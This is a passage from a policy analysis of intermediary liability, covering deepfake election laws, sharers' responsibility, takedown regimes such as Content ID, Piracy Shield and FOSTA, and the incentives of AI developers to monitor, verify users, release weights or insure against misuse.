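Hawaii's law went furthest in covering ordinary people. It defined "distribute" as "to convey information by any means", which would include texting a picture to a cousin. Dawn O'Brien, one of the law's challengers, has about 7,500 Facebook followers and wanted to post an AI-generated picture of President Trump endorsing Hawaii's governor, a Democrat. She could have avoided liability by adding a disclaimer in letters at least as large as any others in the picture, but the judge agreed with an earlier ruling that such a label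 "would kill the joke" in satire.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) explains why the law failed. The law singled out speech about candidates and ballot questions, so the state had to meet strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling reason and the narrowest workable means. Protecting elections is a compelling reason, but the law punished speech that merely risked harming a candidate. Defamation and fraud, which states may punish, typically require actual harm.

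The judge also objected to the exemptions. A platform was liable only if it knew that a post was deceptive and intended to deceive someone in Hawaii, and the developer of the software used to make the fake was entirely exempt. O'Brien could have faced a criminal charge for a post while Facebook faced no liability for hosting it. Kraakman would look first for the party best able to stop the misconduct, but Hawaii's law came close to exempting that party.

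Legislators face legal risk whether they regulate platforms or exempt them. Section 230 limits what states can demand of platforms, and California's removal law failed for that reason, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025) confirms. If a state exempts platforms instead, a judge may treat the exemption as discrimination between speakers, as happened in Hawaii and in the case on AB 2839. Both of those laws had other problems, so removing the exemptions would not have saved them.

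In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the AB 2839 case, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California suggested narrower laws that might survive a legal challenge. California could punish false speech that actually interferes with voting, or false statements about when, where and how to vote. It could also allow only candidates who had suffered real harm to sue, whereas AB 2839 let any recipient sue. Powers Gardner and Cleland favour a similar approach in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology* (2026), partly because a ban that defines AI narrowly lets people tell the same lie with a different tool. This approach is sensible, but it does little about deceivers in other countries and leaves open how to treat the Americans who pass on their lies.

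Even narrow laws can be hard to enforce. Kramer's call was a lie about voting, but a jury acquitted him. In August 2026 a federal appeals court exempted a conservative group from a separate Minnesota law on election misinformation, as Raw Story's *Right-wing group exempted from voting lie ban by court* (2026) reports.

Minnesota's deepfake ban has survived so far for procedural reasons. An appeals court refused to suspend it in February 2026 because the legislator who requested the suspension had waited 16 months to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The social network X also sued, but Goldman (2025), in *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet*, quotes the ruling that X could not challenge the law because it had not shown that it ever spreads deepfakes knowingly or recklessly, or with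 the intent to affect an election. X would almost have to admit to breaking the law in order to challenge it. The ruling also suggests that a platform that leaves the checking to its users faces little risk of liability. X amended its complaint, and Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law* reports that the state has asked the judge to dismiss it again.

AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that in September 2026 a judge stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a political committee and its treasurer, but not against anyone else. The committee had altered photographs of candidates in its flyers, adding pride flags and preferred pronouns. People in Montana who share similar pictures still face some risk until they bring their own cases or a court strikes the law down.

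### How much harm does a sharer add?

The law has traditionally held people responsible for repeating a lie, on the theory that each repetition reaches new people and does new harm. A newspaper that reprinted a libel was generally as liable as the first to print it, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew or should have known what it was selling. Section 230 changed this online, and in 2006 the California Supreme Court held that it protects an individual who reposts someone else's defamatory article.

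The newsreader clip that recommended Larkvoice shows how much sharers can differ in reach. Suppose the clip got a million views and led to 100 of the group's 400 thefts, with losses of $900,000, or 90 cents a view. Suppose also that half the views came from 10,000 ordinary people whose posts reached 50 viewers each, and the other half came from one popular podcaster.

| | Ordinary sharer | Podcaster |
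|---|---|---|
| Views | 50 | 500,000 |
| Share of the losses | $45 | $450,000 |
| Time to check 1,000 clips at five minutes each | 83 hours | 83 hours |

If one clip in 1,000 is a fraud, an ordinary sharer would have to spend 83 hours checking clips to prevent $45 of harm, which no sensible negligence rule would require. The podcaster would prevent $450,000 of harm with the same 83 hours of checking, so the effort is plainly worthwhile. Both harm figures are too high, since some viewers would have seen the clip elsewhere, but the gap between them is so large that this hardly matters.

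Once an ordinary sharer has been clearly warned that the clip is a fraud, a duty to delete it would be a small burden, because deleting a post takes seconds. Yet each sharer's contribution would still be too small to justify a lawsuit, and making one of them pay the whole $900,000 would be absurd. A platform, however, can remove all 10,001 posts after receiving one good notice.

Free-speech law gives little protection to a podcaster who knowingly promotes a fraud. Political fakes are different because their harm is harder to measure. California's expert in *Kohls* cited research that deepfakes can change how people vote or keep them from voting at all, and said such material spreads too fast for governments to counter. This is reasonable evidence that fakes are dangerous, and the judge accepted it as such, but it does not show how much harm any one sharer adds. The other side's expert pointed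 to the notes users attach to misleading posts as a remedy, and the judge found that California had not shown why such remedies would fail.

In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American who reposts a foreign video therefore has much the same free-speech rights as one who reposts a neighbour's. A law on sharing would be most likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only people who knowingly spread a kind of lie that causes definite harm, such as a wrong election date. It would not apply to most people who spread foreign fakes, since most of them believe what they share.

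### Paid commentators and Tenet Media

A foreign government can also pay Americans to speak for it. In September 2024, prosecutors charged two employees of RT, the Russian state broadcaster. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two RT Employees Indicted for Covertly Funding and Directing U.S. Company* accuses them of channelling nearly $10 million to a Tennessee company, widely identified as Tenet Media, which published thousands of videos. The case was not about AI. The alleged wrong was hiding who had paid for the videos, much of whose content was ordinary opinion on subjects such as immigration and inflation.

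The indictment charged the two defendants with conspiring to launder money and to violate the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who do political work for a foreign government to register. Both were at large when it became public. Prosecutors did not charge the American commentators, whom federal officials described as unwitting, according to Michigan Public's *How Russian operatives covertly hired U.S. influencers to create viral videos* (2024). Two of them, Tim Pool and Benny Johnson, said they were victims. The indictment describes a false profile of a wealthy backer, written to satisfy a commentator who had asked who was paying.

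The pay might have prompted someone to ask more questions. CBS News' *U.S. says Russia funded media company that paid right-wing influencers millions* reports that one commentator's contract promised $400,000 a month plus a $100,000 signing bonus, and another's $100,000 a video. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *US authorities indict two RT employees for covertly funding Russian propaganda* reports that the videos drew over 16 million YouTube views, so the Russians were paying roughly 60 cents a view, far more than advertisers usually do. Under the export rules, a chip seller offered a price like that would have to treat it as a red flag and resolve it.

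A similar duty could work for highly paid commentators. They would have to find out and disclose who is paying them, but not judge whether their opinions are true. American courts have generally accepted requirements to disclose who funds political messages more readily than limits on what the messages say. The duty would also fall on people with large audiences and enough money to hire a lawyer, not the thousands who repost their videos for free. But a determined intelligence service can invent a more convincing backer, and a commentator who checked carefully and was still deceived should not be liable.

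### India's three-hour rule

Under Indian rules that took effect on 20 February 2026, platforms must label AI-generated content and remove unlawful material within three hours of a notice. A platform that does not comply can lose its safe harbour. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) reports that platforms previously had 36 hours. California's failed law allowed 72 hours, and the US federal Take It Down Act allows 48 for intimate images.

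All the laws about sharers have the same weakness, because a court decides long after the election. Fast removal addresses this. If a clip's audience doubles every hour, a fake with 1,000 views when the notice arrives has 8,000 after three hours and over a million after ten. But three hours is not long enough to find out whether a politician really said something. Hairsine (2026), in *India tightens AI rules for social media platforms*, notes that the deadline applies to requests from the authorities, so the company can do as officials say. This spares it from judging the content, much as a British court order does, but no judge need be involved. A government that wanted to suppress an embarrassing but genuine video could call it unlawful, and few companies would risk their safe harbour to test that claim.

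The labelling duty works more gradually. Chambers explains that large platforms must ask users whether their content is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and label synthetic content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* adds that synthetic material must carry information about its origin. An honest filmmaker will comply, but the Larkvoice group would declare that its newsreader was real, and the platform would then depend on software to detect the lie. If the software missed it, the clip could be more convincing than it would have been without the labelling rule, because viewers who are used to seeing labels on fakes may trust a video that has none.

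## What intermediaries did when liability reached them

For more than twenty years, internet companies have faced pressure like that on India's platforms, and researchers have measured some of their responses. A company can filter what passes through its service, check who its users are, charge more, refuse a whole class of customers, or leave the market.

| Response | Example | What happened to the harm |
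|---|---|---|
| Filtering | YouTube matches uploads against copyrighted works; Italian internet providers block pirate streams | Unmeasured on YouTube; partly moved in Italy |
| Identity checks | Pornography sites check visitors' ages in some American states | Partly moved |
| Higher prices | No clear example | Unmeasured |
| Refusing a class of customers | Craigslist closes its personal advertisements | Mostly moved |
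| Leaving a market | Small websites shut out British users | Unmeasured |

### Filtering on YouTube

To keep its safe harbour under American copyright law, YouTube mainly has to remove infringing videos when a copyright owner complains. It does not have to look for them. In 2007, the year the media company Viacom sued it for $1 billion, YouTube went further by introducing Content ID, software that compares new uploads with works supplied by film studios, record labels and other large copyright owners. Each owner decides in advance whether to block a matching video, track its audience, or take its advertising revenue.

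TorrentFreak (2022), a news site that covers copyright, counted 1.48 billion Content ID claims on YouTube in 2021. YouTube handled over 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022 and 2.2 billion Content ID claims in 2024 (TorrentFreak, *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*). Software made more than 99% of the 2024 claims. In the great majority of cases, the copyright owner took the advertising money and left the video up. These payments have passed $12 billion since the system began.

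Errors are harder to count. According to YouTube, uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of the 2024 claims and won over 70% of those disputes. In late 2022 they disputed 0.43% of automated claims. If that rate held in 2024, they would have filed about 9.5 million disputes that year and won more than 6.6 million.

That figure could overstate mistakes, because an uploader wins by default if the owner does not reply in time, even if the claim was sound. It could also understate them, because many people with a good defence never use it, either because they don't know the law or because they fear a formal penalty against their channel. Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* concluded from the company's first set of figures, for early 2021, that over-blocking is real. The figures support that conclusion, but they cannot show what share of all claims are wrong.

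These reports count claims rather than lost sales, so they don't measure whether piracy fell. YouTube could also use advertising revenue to compensate a record label for a copied song, an option few other intermediaries have. A platform that detected the Larkvoice clip could not make it harmless by sending Ruth the advertising money.

### Complaints that hosts do not check

Most websites have no system like Content ID and rely on complaints. In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom tested how carefully hosts read them. It placed a text from 1871, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch hosting companies, then complained from a free email account in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven companies removed the text. The sample was tiny and limited to one country, but the complaint was certainly false, so each removal was clearly a mistake.

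Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield published a much larger audit in 2016. They examined a random sample from 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them sent to Google's search engine over six months. In 4.2% of requests, which would be about 4.5 million in the full set, the page complained about did not match the work the sender claimed to own. Another 28.4% were questionable for other reasons, such as a possible fair use defence or a failure to identify the material properly.

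The two percentages deserve different weight, because a mismatch is a plain mistake, while a request with a formal defect may still concern a pirated film. The audit shows that a notice rule can produce many errors even when nobody acts in bad faith, because the senders use software too. It looked at requests rather than removals, so it does not show how many lawful pages disappeared.

### Italy's thirty-minute blocks

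Italy left the decision about what to block almost entirely to the complainant. Since February 2024, football leagues and other rights holders have entered the addresses of pirate streams into Piracy Shield, a system run by the communications regulator, AGCOM. Internet providers must block each address within 30 minutes, and neither they nor AGCOM checks it first.

A rights holder can list a site's name or its server's numerical address for blocking. Blocking an address is riskier because thousands of unrelated sites may share it. In the system's first month, blocking one address belonging to Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, made more than 40,000 sites unreachable from Italy. That October, a rights holder listed a name that Google Drive depends on, and Italians lost the service for hours.

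AGCOM does not publish the list, so *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, used a leaked copy with about 10,900 IP addresses and 42,700 domain names, checked against two public lookup tools. The researchers then searched internet records for other sites that depended on the same addresses and visited those that still responded. In June 2025 they found 510 sites unrelated to streaming that the system was still blocking at least in part, and another 665 that it had affected earlier. Blocks on 131 IP addresses caused all but two of the 510 cases. Blocking affected domain names, including pirate ones, for an average of about 320 days.

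The true number is probably higher, since over 800 of the sites that responded were impossible to classify and many others no longer worked. The harm to Italians may still have been modest in most cases. Only nine of the 510 sites were Italian, including a car mechanic's and a convent's, and many of the rest probably had few Italian visitors. But the owners were unlikely to discover the problem, because no one told them. A Portuguese hosting company noticed only when its email stopped reaching Italian customers.

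Pirates adapted by moving their sites to new addresses. Sommese and colleagues followed 6,630 blocked domain names and found that 4,039 later pointed to at least one new IP address that was not on the blocklist. The names themselves remained blocked for most Italians, so the moves mainly helped viewers who looked up sites through an outside directory service. TorrentFreak's *Sports Piracy Damages Soar in Italy Despite ‘Piracy Shield’ Blocking Efforts* reports that rights holders' estimated losses kept rising. No study has settled whether they would have risen faster without the blocks.

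About 77% of the blocked IP addresses were in the EU, where a rights holder can often pursue the host. The German rule on blocking would normally require the rights holder to do that before seeking a block. The Italian system starts with the block because a football match is over in two hours.

The largest dispute so far is with Cloudflare, which refused to take part. In January 2026 AGCOM fined it more than €14 million for not blocking listed sites in its public directory service, which people use worldwide. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, objected that no judge had reviewed the orders, and threatened to remove the company's servers from Italian cities and stop giving Italian users free security services. Italian internet providers cannot make such a threat, which may be one reason they have mostly complied.

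### Craigslist, Backpage and FOSTA

The best-studied case involves advertisements for paid sex. Some advertisers were adults working by choice, and others were selling children or people they had coerced. The classified site Craigslist closed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers moved to a competitor, Backpage, and to other parts of Craigslist.

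In 2018 Congress passed FOSTA, which removed part of Section 230's protection from sites that knowingly assist sex trafficking. The law also made it a crime to run a site with the intent to promote prostitution. Craigslist shut its entire American personals section on 23 March, two days after the Senate vote and before the bill became law, so people looking for an ordinary date lost it too. Federal authorities seized Backpage under older laws on 6 April, five days before the president signed FOSTA.

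GAO's *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a review by Congress's auditors, found that prosecutors had hardly used FOSTA. They brought at least 11 cases against people who controlled such sites between 2014 and 2020, and only one included the law's aggravated offence, which carries up to 25 years in prison. Prosecutors were already succeeding with racketeering and money laundering charges. By March 2021, no victim had received restitution or damages under the new provisions, and a court had dismissed the only civil suit. A GAO official told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that three years was too short to call the law useless.

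Many sites moved their servers and registrations abroad. The moves also deprived investigators of a source of evidence. Backpage had generally answered legal requests, but a foreign site might take months or years to produce records, if it produced them at all. According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau had become much less able to find victims and traffickers. The seizure and the law came so close together that nobody can say which of them drove the sites away. Craigslist's decision is clearer evidence of the effect of threatened liability, because nobody had seized anything when it closed the section.

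*Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns* (Zeng, Smith and Danaher, 2022) compared up to 153 American cities before and after the two closures. Every city lost both sites, so any effect on crime should have been largest in the cities that had used them most heavily. By the seventh month, each advertisement lost from Craigslist or Backpage had led to 0.73 new ones on other sites. More than three quarters of the increase went to sites outside the United States.

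The study found no statistically significant effect on crime. The ranges in the table follow from its standard errors.

| Outcome | Best estimate | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Reported sex trafficking cases | −2.5% | −26% to +41% |
| Prostitution arrests | +5.7% | −1% to +13% |
| Killings of women | −1.6% | −19% to +26% |
| Reported rapes | +2.0% | −3% to +8% |

Zeng and colleagues describe these results as precise, which is fair for rapes but not for trafficking. The trafficking figures are consistent with the law having cut trafficking by a fifth or raised it by a third. Reported cases are also a poor measure of actual trafficking, particularly if the police have lost a source of leads. The data on killings and rapes cover all victims, not only people who sell sex, and the study ends nine months after the closures.

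The table's range for killings is wide enough to include the rise that earlier work on Craigslist could imply. Cunningham, DeAngelo and Tripp (2024), in *Did Craigslist’s Erotic Services Reduce Female Homicide and Rape?*, relied on the site opening its erotic section in different cities at different times. Earlier versions of the study estimated that the section cut killings of women by 10% to 17%, probably because sellers could screen clients and work indoors. If closing the sites had fully reversed a 17% fall, killings would have risen by about 20%, which is within the table's range.

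Some of the same researchers later reached a more favourable view of the law. In *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, a preliminary draft, Zeng, Chen and colleagues studied prices on a site where buyers review sellers. After FOSTA, prices for the youngest group rose by 7% to 17% relative to those for older sellers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that fewer minors were for sale, since scarcity raises prices. They also note that some surviving sites had tightened their rules on trafficking.

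This is an ingenious way to study a trade that leaves few records, but the inference is indirect. The site did not let reviewers enter an age under 18, so the draft relies on guesses about which sellers might be minors. Prices could also have risen because traffickers charged more for taking a greater risk. And the site's main competitor had just blocked American visitors, which probably brought the site new customers with different tastes and budgets.

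People who sell sex mostly describe the law as harmful. In an advocacy group's survey, quoted in Reason's *Deplatforming Doesn't Make Sex Work Safer*, 11% of respondents said they had turned to street work for the first time after FOSTA, as did 17% of trafficking survivors. Blunt and Wolf's *Erased* reports similar accounts of lost income and greater exposure to violence. Neither sample was random, and people whom the law had hurt had more reason to respond. But the danger they describe is real. Shah's *The illegal market for sex in the United States* (2026) cites an English survey in which 44% of street workers reported violence from a client, compared with 18% of indoor workers.

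There is strong evidence that the advertisements moved, but only weak evidence about whether trafficking fell. Nudify services have also reappeared elsewhere.

### Leaving Britain

Britain's Online Safety Act applies to almost any site where users can post for others to see, including small forums. Since March 2025, operators have had to assess the risk of illegal content and take steps against it. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is larger. In theory, a careful operator can predict what these duties will cost.

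Some operators closed their sites or blocked British users rather than test whether they would be held liable. Dee Kitchen, who ran a London cycling forum and hosted about 300 other small communities, announced in December 2024 that all of them would close the day before the duties began. Members later arranged to keep the cycling forum going. Civitai, an image-model sharing site, blocked British visitors in July 2025. Volunteers keep lists of such withdrawals, but there seems to be no systematic count, and it is impossible to tell from a list how many sites would have closed anyway.

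No one has measured the effect on harm either. A cycling forum probably caused very little, and its members could move to a Facebook group. Civitai posed a greater risk, but its withdrawal only partly protects British women, because someone in another country can still download a model from the site and use it to make a fake picture of a woman in Leeds.

The Erotic Review, the main competitor of the site that the FOSTA draft studied, blocked visitors from the United States in the same way from April 2018 until December 2019.

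### Identity checks and higher prices

Age checks offer the best evidence on identification, although they screen a site's visitors rather than the people who might harm others. Many American states now require pornography sites to check ages. Pornhub did so in Louisiana but blocked visitors from most of the other states with such laws. In 2025 David Lang and colleagues compared Google searches in states that had passed these laws with searches in a weighted mix of states that had not. Searches for Pornhub fell by about half. Searches for a large competitor that ignored the laws rose by 48%, and searches for virtual private networks, which hide a visitor's location, rose by 24%.

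These figures measure searches rather than visits, and they do not separate children from adults. A 12-year-old may give up where an adult would look for a workaround, so the laws could still protect some children. But the company that obeyed the laws lost visitors to one that did not. A phone carrier that checks its customers' identities could likewise lose business to a lax competitor, unless the regulator can cut the competitor off.

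There is even less evidence on prices, although in Hua and Spier's model a high price can be enough to keep harmful firms out. The evidence is scarce partly because many of these services were free. A free forum cannot easily pass on the expected cost of a fine, because most members will leave if it starts charging. It can only drop the risky part of the service or close, much as Hamdani predicted for intermediaries that collect little of what their users gain. Banks could have charged small charities more to cover the cost of sanctions checks, but many closed the accounts instead.

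### Collateral censorship

Lawyers call it collateral censorship when fear of liability leads one private party to suppress another's speech. The term is narrower than over-removal, which also covers the removal of lawful goods and customers. The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in *Smith v. California* (1959), before the phrase existed. Los Angeles had made it a crime for a bookseller to stock an obscene book, even if he did not know what was in it. The Court struck the rule down because a cautious seller would stock only what he had time to read, and the public would lose lawful books as well as obscene ones.

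Spier and Van Loo make the usual reply, that software can now check everything an intermediary carries. YouTube's record gives them some support. TorrentFreak (2023) reports that uploaders disputed 0.94% of manual Content ID claims in late 2022, more than twice the rate for automated ones. Software apparently did no worse than people, and it handled about 200 times as many claims.

But Content ID has an easier task than most filters because it looks for copies of files it already has. Deciding whether a new video is defamatory, or whether an advertisement conceals trafficking, requires facts that may not be in the file. Even with its easier task, Content ID depends on owners being honest and careful. In one case, a news channel submitted public footage of a NASA Mars rover as its own, and the system made claims against everyone else who had used it, including NASA.

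When harms are rare, a filter's accuracy matters more than its cost. Suppose one upload in 1,000 is unlawful, and a filter catches 95% of those but also flags 1% of lawful uploads. Out of a million uploads, it removes 950 unlawful ones and 9,990 lawful ones. Halving the cost of the software would not change that ratio. Cutting the error rate on lawful uploads to 0.1% would reduce wrongful removals to 999, roughly one for each correct removal. A platform could also have a person review flagged uploads before removing them, but that would make screening more expensive.

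The benefits of better software also depend on who can use it. Google said in 2018 that it had spent more than $100 million on Content ID. TorrentFreak (2022) reported that only 4,773 copyright owners used the system in the first half of 2022, although hundreds of thousands sent claims to YouTube across all channels. A small forum can rent a simpler filter, but its owner must still deal with the filter's mistakes and answer to the regulator for whatever it misses.

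## What AI developers have reason to do

A model developer facing liability can filter, check customers, charge more or leave a market, much as websites have done. Unlike most websites, it can also publish its model's weights, after which it has no users to monitor. Which option costs least depends on what triggers liability.

### One developer under four rules

Suppose a developer earns the same whether it hosts a model or publishes the weights. If nobody monitors the users, their misuse causes $10 million of harm. Monitoring the hosted model costs $2 million and cuts the harm to $4 million. The developer knows of $2 million of the remaining harm, perhaps because it recognised some users too late. It could also spend $5 million moving its staff and money to a country whose courts would not enforce a judgment against it, and then stop monitoring. The table gives the cost of each choice in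 millions of dollars.

| The developer is liable for | Host and monitor | Host without looking | Release the weights | Move beyond enforcement | Cheapest choice | Harm that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the misuse it knows about | 4 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Don't look | 10 |
| All harm, but only from hosted models | 6 | 10 | 0 | 5 | Release | 10 |
| All harm, from hosted and released models | 6 | 10 | 10 | 5 | Leave, or monitor if it cannot leave | 10, or 4 if it stays |
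| The same, with a safe harbour for adequate monitoring | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 | Monitor and stay | 4 |

The first result does not depend on the $2 million of known misuse. Even if the law forgave a developer that acted promptly on the misuse it found, monitoring would still cost $2 million and ignorance nothing. American export rules, however, treat someone who deliberately avoids the facts as knowing them. If a court might do the same here and charge the developer the full $10 million, hosting without monitoring would cost more on average than monitoring and paying for the known misuse once the chance of such a ruling passed 40%. The developer could still avoid that risk by releasing the weights, since it would then have no usage records to ignore.

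The second result depends on the assumption that hosting a model and releasing its weights earn equal revenue. If a company earned $7 million more from hosting, releasing the weights would save it $6 million but lose it $7 million, so it would keep hosting. Its cheapest choice would then be to move beyond the reach of enforcement for $5 million, or to monitor if it could not move. A rule that covers only hosted models therefore encourages weight release mainly among developers that earn little from hosting.

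The third result assumes that victims can trace harm from a released model as easily as harm from a hosted one. Ruth could not, because the group had removed the watermark. If victims could trace only 40% of the harm to the developer, releasing the weights would cost $4 million and would again be the cheapest choice, even though the law treated both kinds of model alike. The result also depends on a difference of only $1 million between the costs of leaving and monitoring. If moving cost $7 million, the developer would stay.

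The safe harbour works only if someone defines adequate monitoring correctly. Suppose another $1 million of monitoring would cut the harm from $4 million to $1million. A developer with a safe harbour would not spend the money unless the conditions required it. Under full liability it would, and its total cost would be $4 million, which is less than the cost of leaving. Full liability therefore does better than the safe harbour when there are cheap extra precautions that regulators don't know about.

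Existing law mixes these rules. Europe's hosting exemption comes closest to the first, and American law on aiding a wrong is often even more lenient. The Product Liability Directive resembles the second for developers that qualify for its open-source exemption. German criminal law, as interpreted in the study of child abuse images, resembles the third because it also applies to downloaded models.

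### Developers that look anyway

The largest AI developers look for risks in their models, at least where they think a capability is dangerous, even though a developer in the United States would do best not to look if its only concern were the damages it might have to pay.

In February 2026 OpenAI began checking the identities of people who wanted its models to refuse fewer requests about computer security. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes how the company extended the scheme in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Users who do more to prove that they are defenders get more access, and the highest tiers get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a less restricted version that can, for example, examine compiled software for malware. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift from restricting what models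 can do towards verifying users.

Anthropic also checks identities for some uses. According to its *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona, holds the images. The Larkvoice group's false business name might not have passed that check, though the group could have paid someone with a real company to complete it.

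Both developers have also limited zero-retention agreements, under which a developer keeps no copy of what a customer sends and so cannot review it later. OpenAI warned that users of its more permissive models might not get such terms, particularly if they came through another company's platform. Anthropic went further by requiring customers of its Fable 5 model to let it keep their data for 30 days. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that this requirement "carries real costs for us with customers", so the cost of monitoring includes lost sales as well as staff and software.

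That statement also illustrates a risk that the table leaves out. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It replied that the flaw was narrow and that other public models could find the same software vulnerabilities, but it switched both models off for everyone. It did not explain why it could not block only foreigners, but a company that has never asked its users' nationality has no quick way to tell which of them are foreign.

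Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* suggests that the order probably rested on a power to tell a company privately that it needs an export licence, and calls the order's breadth unprecedented. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the suspension ended in stages. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos first, and both models were available to their usual users again by 1 July. Anthropic promised to give officials early access to future models for testing.

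The order did not require anyone to prove in court that a user had harmed someone. The threat of another such order probably matters more to Anthropic, which is worth almost $1 trillion and preparing to sell shares, than a few million dollars in damages, and it gives the company a reason to know who its customers are. But that threat can't fully explain Anthropic's precautions, because the company had restricted Mythos to selected users and imposed the 30-day rule before the order came. Reputation and the company's own views about risk presumably played a part.

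xAI responded to pressure more narrowly. In January 2026, after Malaysia and Indonesia had blocked Grok over sexualised images, the company said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people into revealing clothing where the law forbids it. It also said that only paying subscribers could now create images, so that it could hold abusers accountable. Kurtenbach (2026), in *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal*, reports that the Associated Press found the tool still working on free accounts the next morning. A payment card is a cheap identity check, but it does nothing if users can get in without one.

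### Blocking a country and ignoring its courts

A company can leave a jurisdiction by ending service to the people there and losing their business, or by keeping its staff and money elsewhere while still serving them. The $5 million option in the table is the second kind of exit.

Civitai blocked British visitors. In its notice, copied in the forum post *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*, it blamed age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff, and said a team of its size could not manage them. In 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, contacted 25 adult and messaging services that it considered high risk. Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* reports that several adopted software that recognises known intimate images, and several others blocked British users. The same rule led some services to take precautions and others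 to leave Britain, probably because British users were worth more to some services than to others.

Blocking British users does not always end a site's dealings with the regulator. Ofcom (2025) said that sites which had restricted British access would stay on its watchlist, and it fined 4chan, an American message board, £20,000 when it failed to engage. Collecting a fine from a company without British assets is harder than imposing it, and Reed Smith notes that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service over an unpaid fine alone. A company in 4chan's position may find it much cheaper to ignore the regulator than to pay for half the harm its users cause.

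A leading AI developer would find it expensive to move its headquarters to escape liability for users' misuse. It needs scarce chips, specialised staff and large business customers, most of which are in countries with working courts. No major developer seems to have made such a move.

Developers also block regions for their own reasons. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on customers in places such as China to companies controlled by owners there, because barred firms had been buying access through foreign subsidiaries (Anthropic, *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). RTÉ reports that the test is direct or indirect ownership of more than 50%, and that some people in China use virtual private networks to reach American chatbots. Like the ownership tests in sanctions law, this one fails when a friend of the barred owner owns the company on paper. But it lets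 Anthropic refuse a customer before anyone is harmed, whereas a developer that has published its model's weights can only write the ban into a licence.

### Insurers, indemnities and subsidiaries

A developer that stays can try to pass the cost to someone else, but insurers are increasingly reluctant to take it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, offers three clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and claims such as defamation. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports growing interest in the clauses but doesn't give the number of insurers using them. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* names AIG, Great American and WR Berkley among the companies that asked regulators for permission to exclude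 AI risks.

Berkley's "absolute" exclusion, for policies that protect directors and professionals, affects many companies besides AI developers. It rules out claims that a policyholder failed to spot content someone else had made with AI. A company that carried the Larkvoice newsreader clip without recognising it as a fake could therefore lose its cover. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Hidden C-Suite Risk Of AI Failures* adds that such clauses are not yet standard, so companies can still avoid them fairly easily.

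Insurers have a reasonable argument for AI exclusions. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the standard clauses, says that without them an insurer might refuse to cover a business at all. But an exclusion also makes disputes more likely. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) points out that it can be hard to prove whether AI played a part in a cyberattack, and Ruth's insurer could have the same trouble proving whether the grandson's voice was synthetic. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning of "real confusion and uncertainty".

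Some insurers see covering AI as an opportunity instead. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* describes new AI policies from Munich Re and from Armilla, a start-up working with Lloyd's of London. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers are writing AI cover into ordinary policies.

The largest developers can't buy enough insurance to cover the claims they might face. Insurance Journal (2025) relayed a report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Another source put the figure much lower, but all the sources agreed that it fell far short of OpenAI's potential claims. The company had considered setting aside investors' money, possibly in a captive, an insurer that a business owns to cover its own risks. Self-insurance at least preserves the incentive to take care, because the developer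 pays for its own losses.

A thinly funded subsidiary has the opposite effect. Suppose the developer in the table puts its model into a company with $1 million and no insurance. Under the third rule, that company can lose at most $1 million, so it will not spend $2 million on monitoring. Courts sometimes make a parent company pay, but usually only if it has abused the separation between the two companies. There seems to be no well-documented case of a major developer doing this to avoid misuse claims, which may be partly because business customers want a promise from a company that can keep it.

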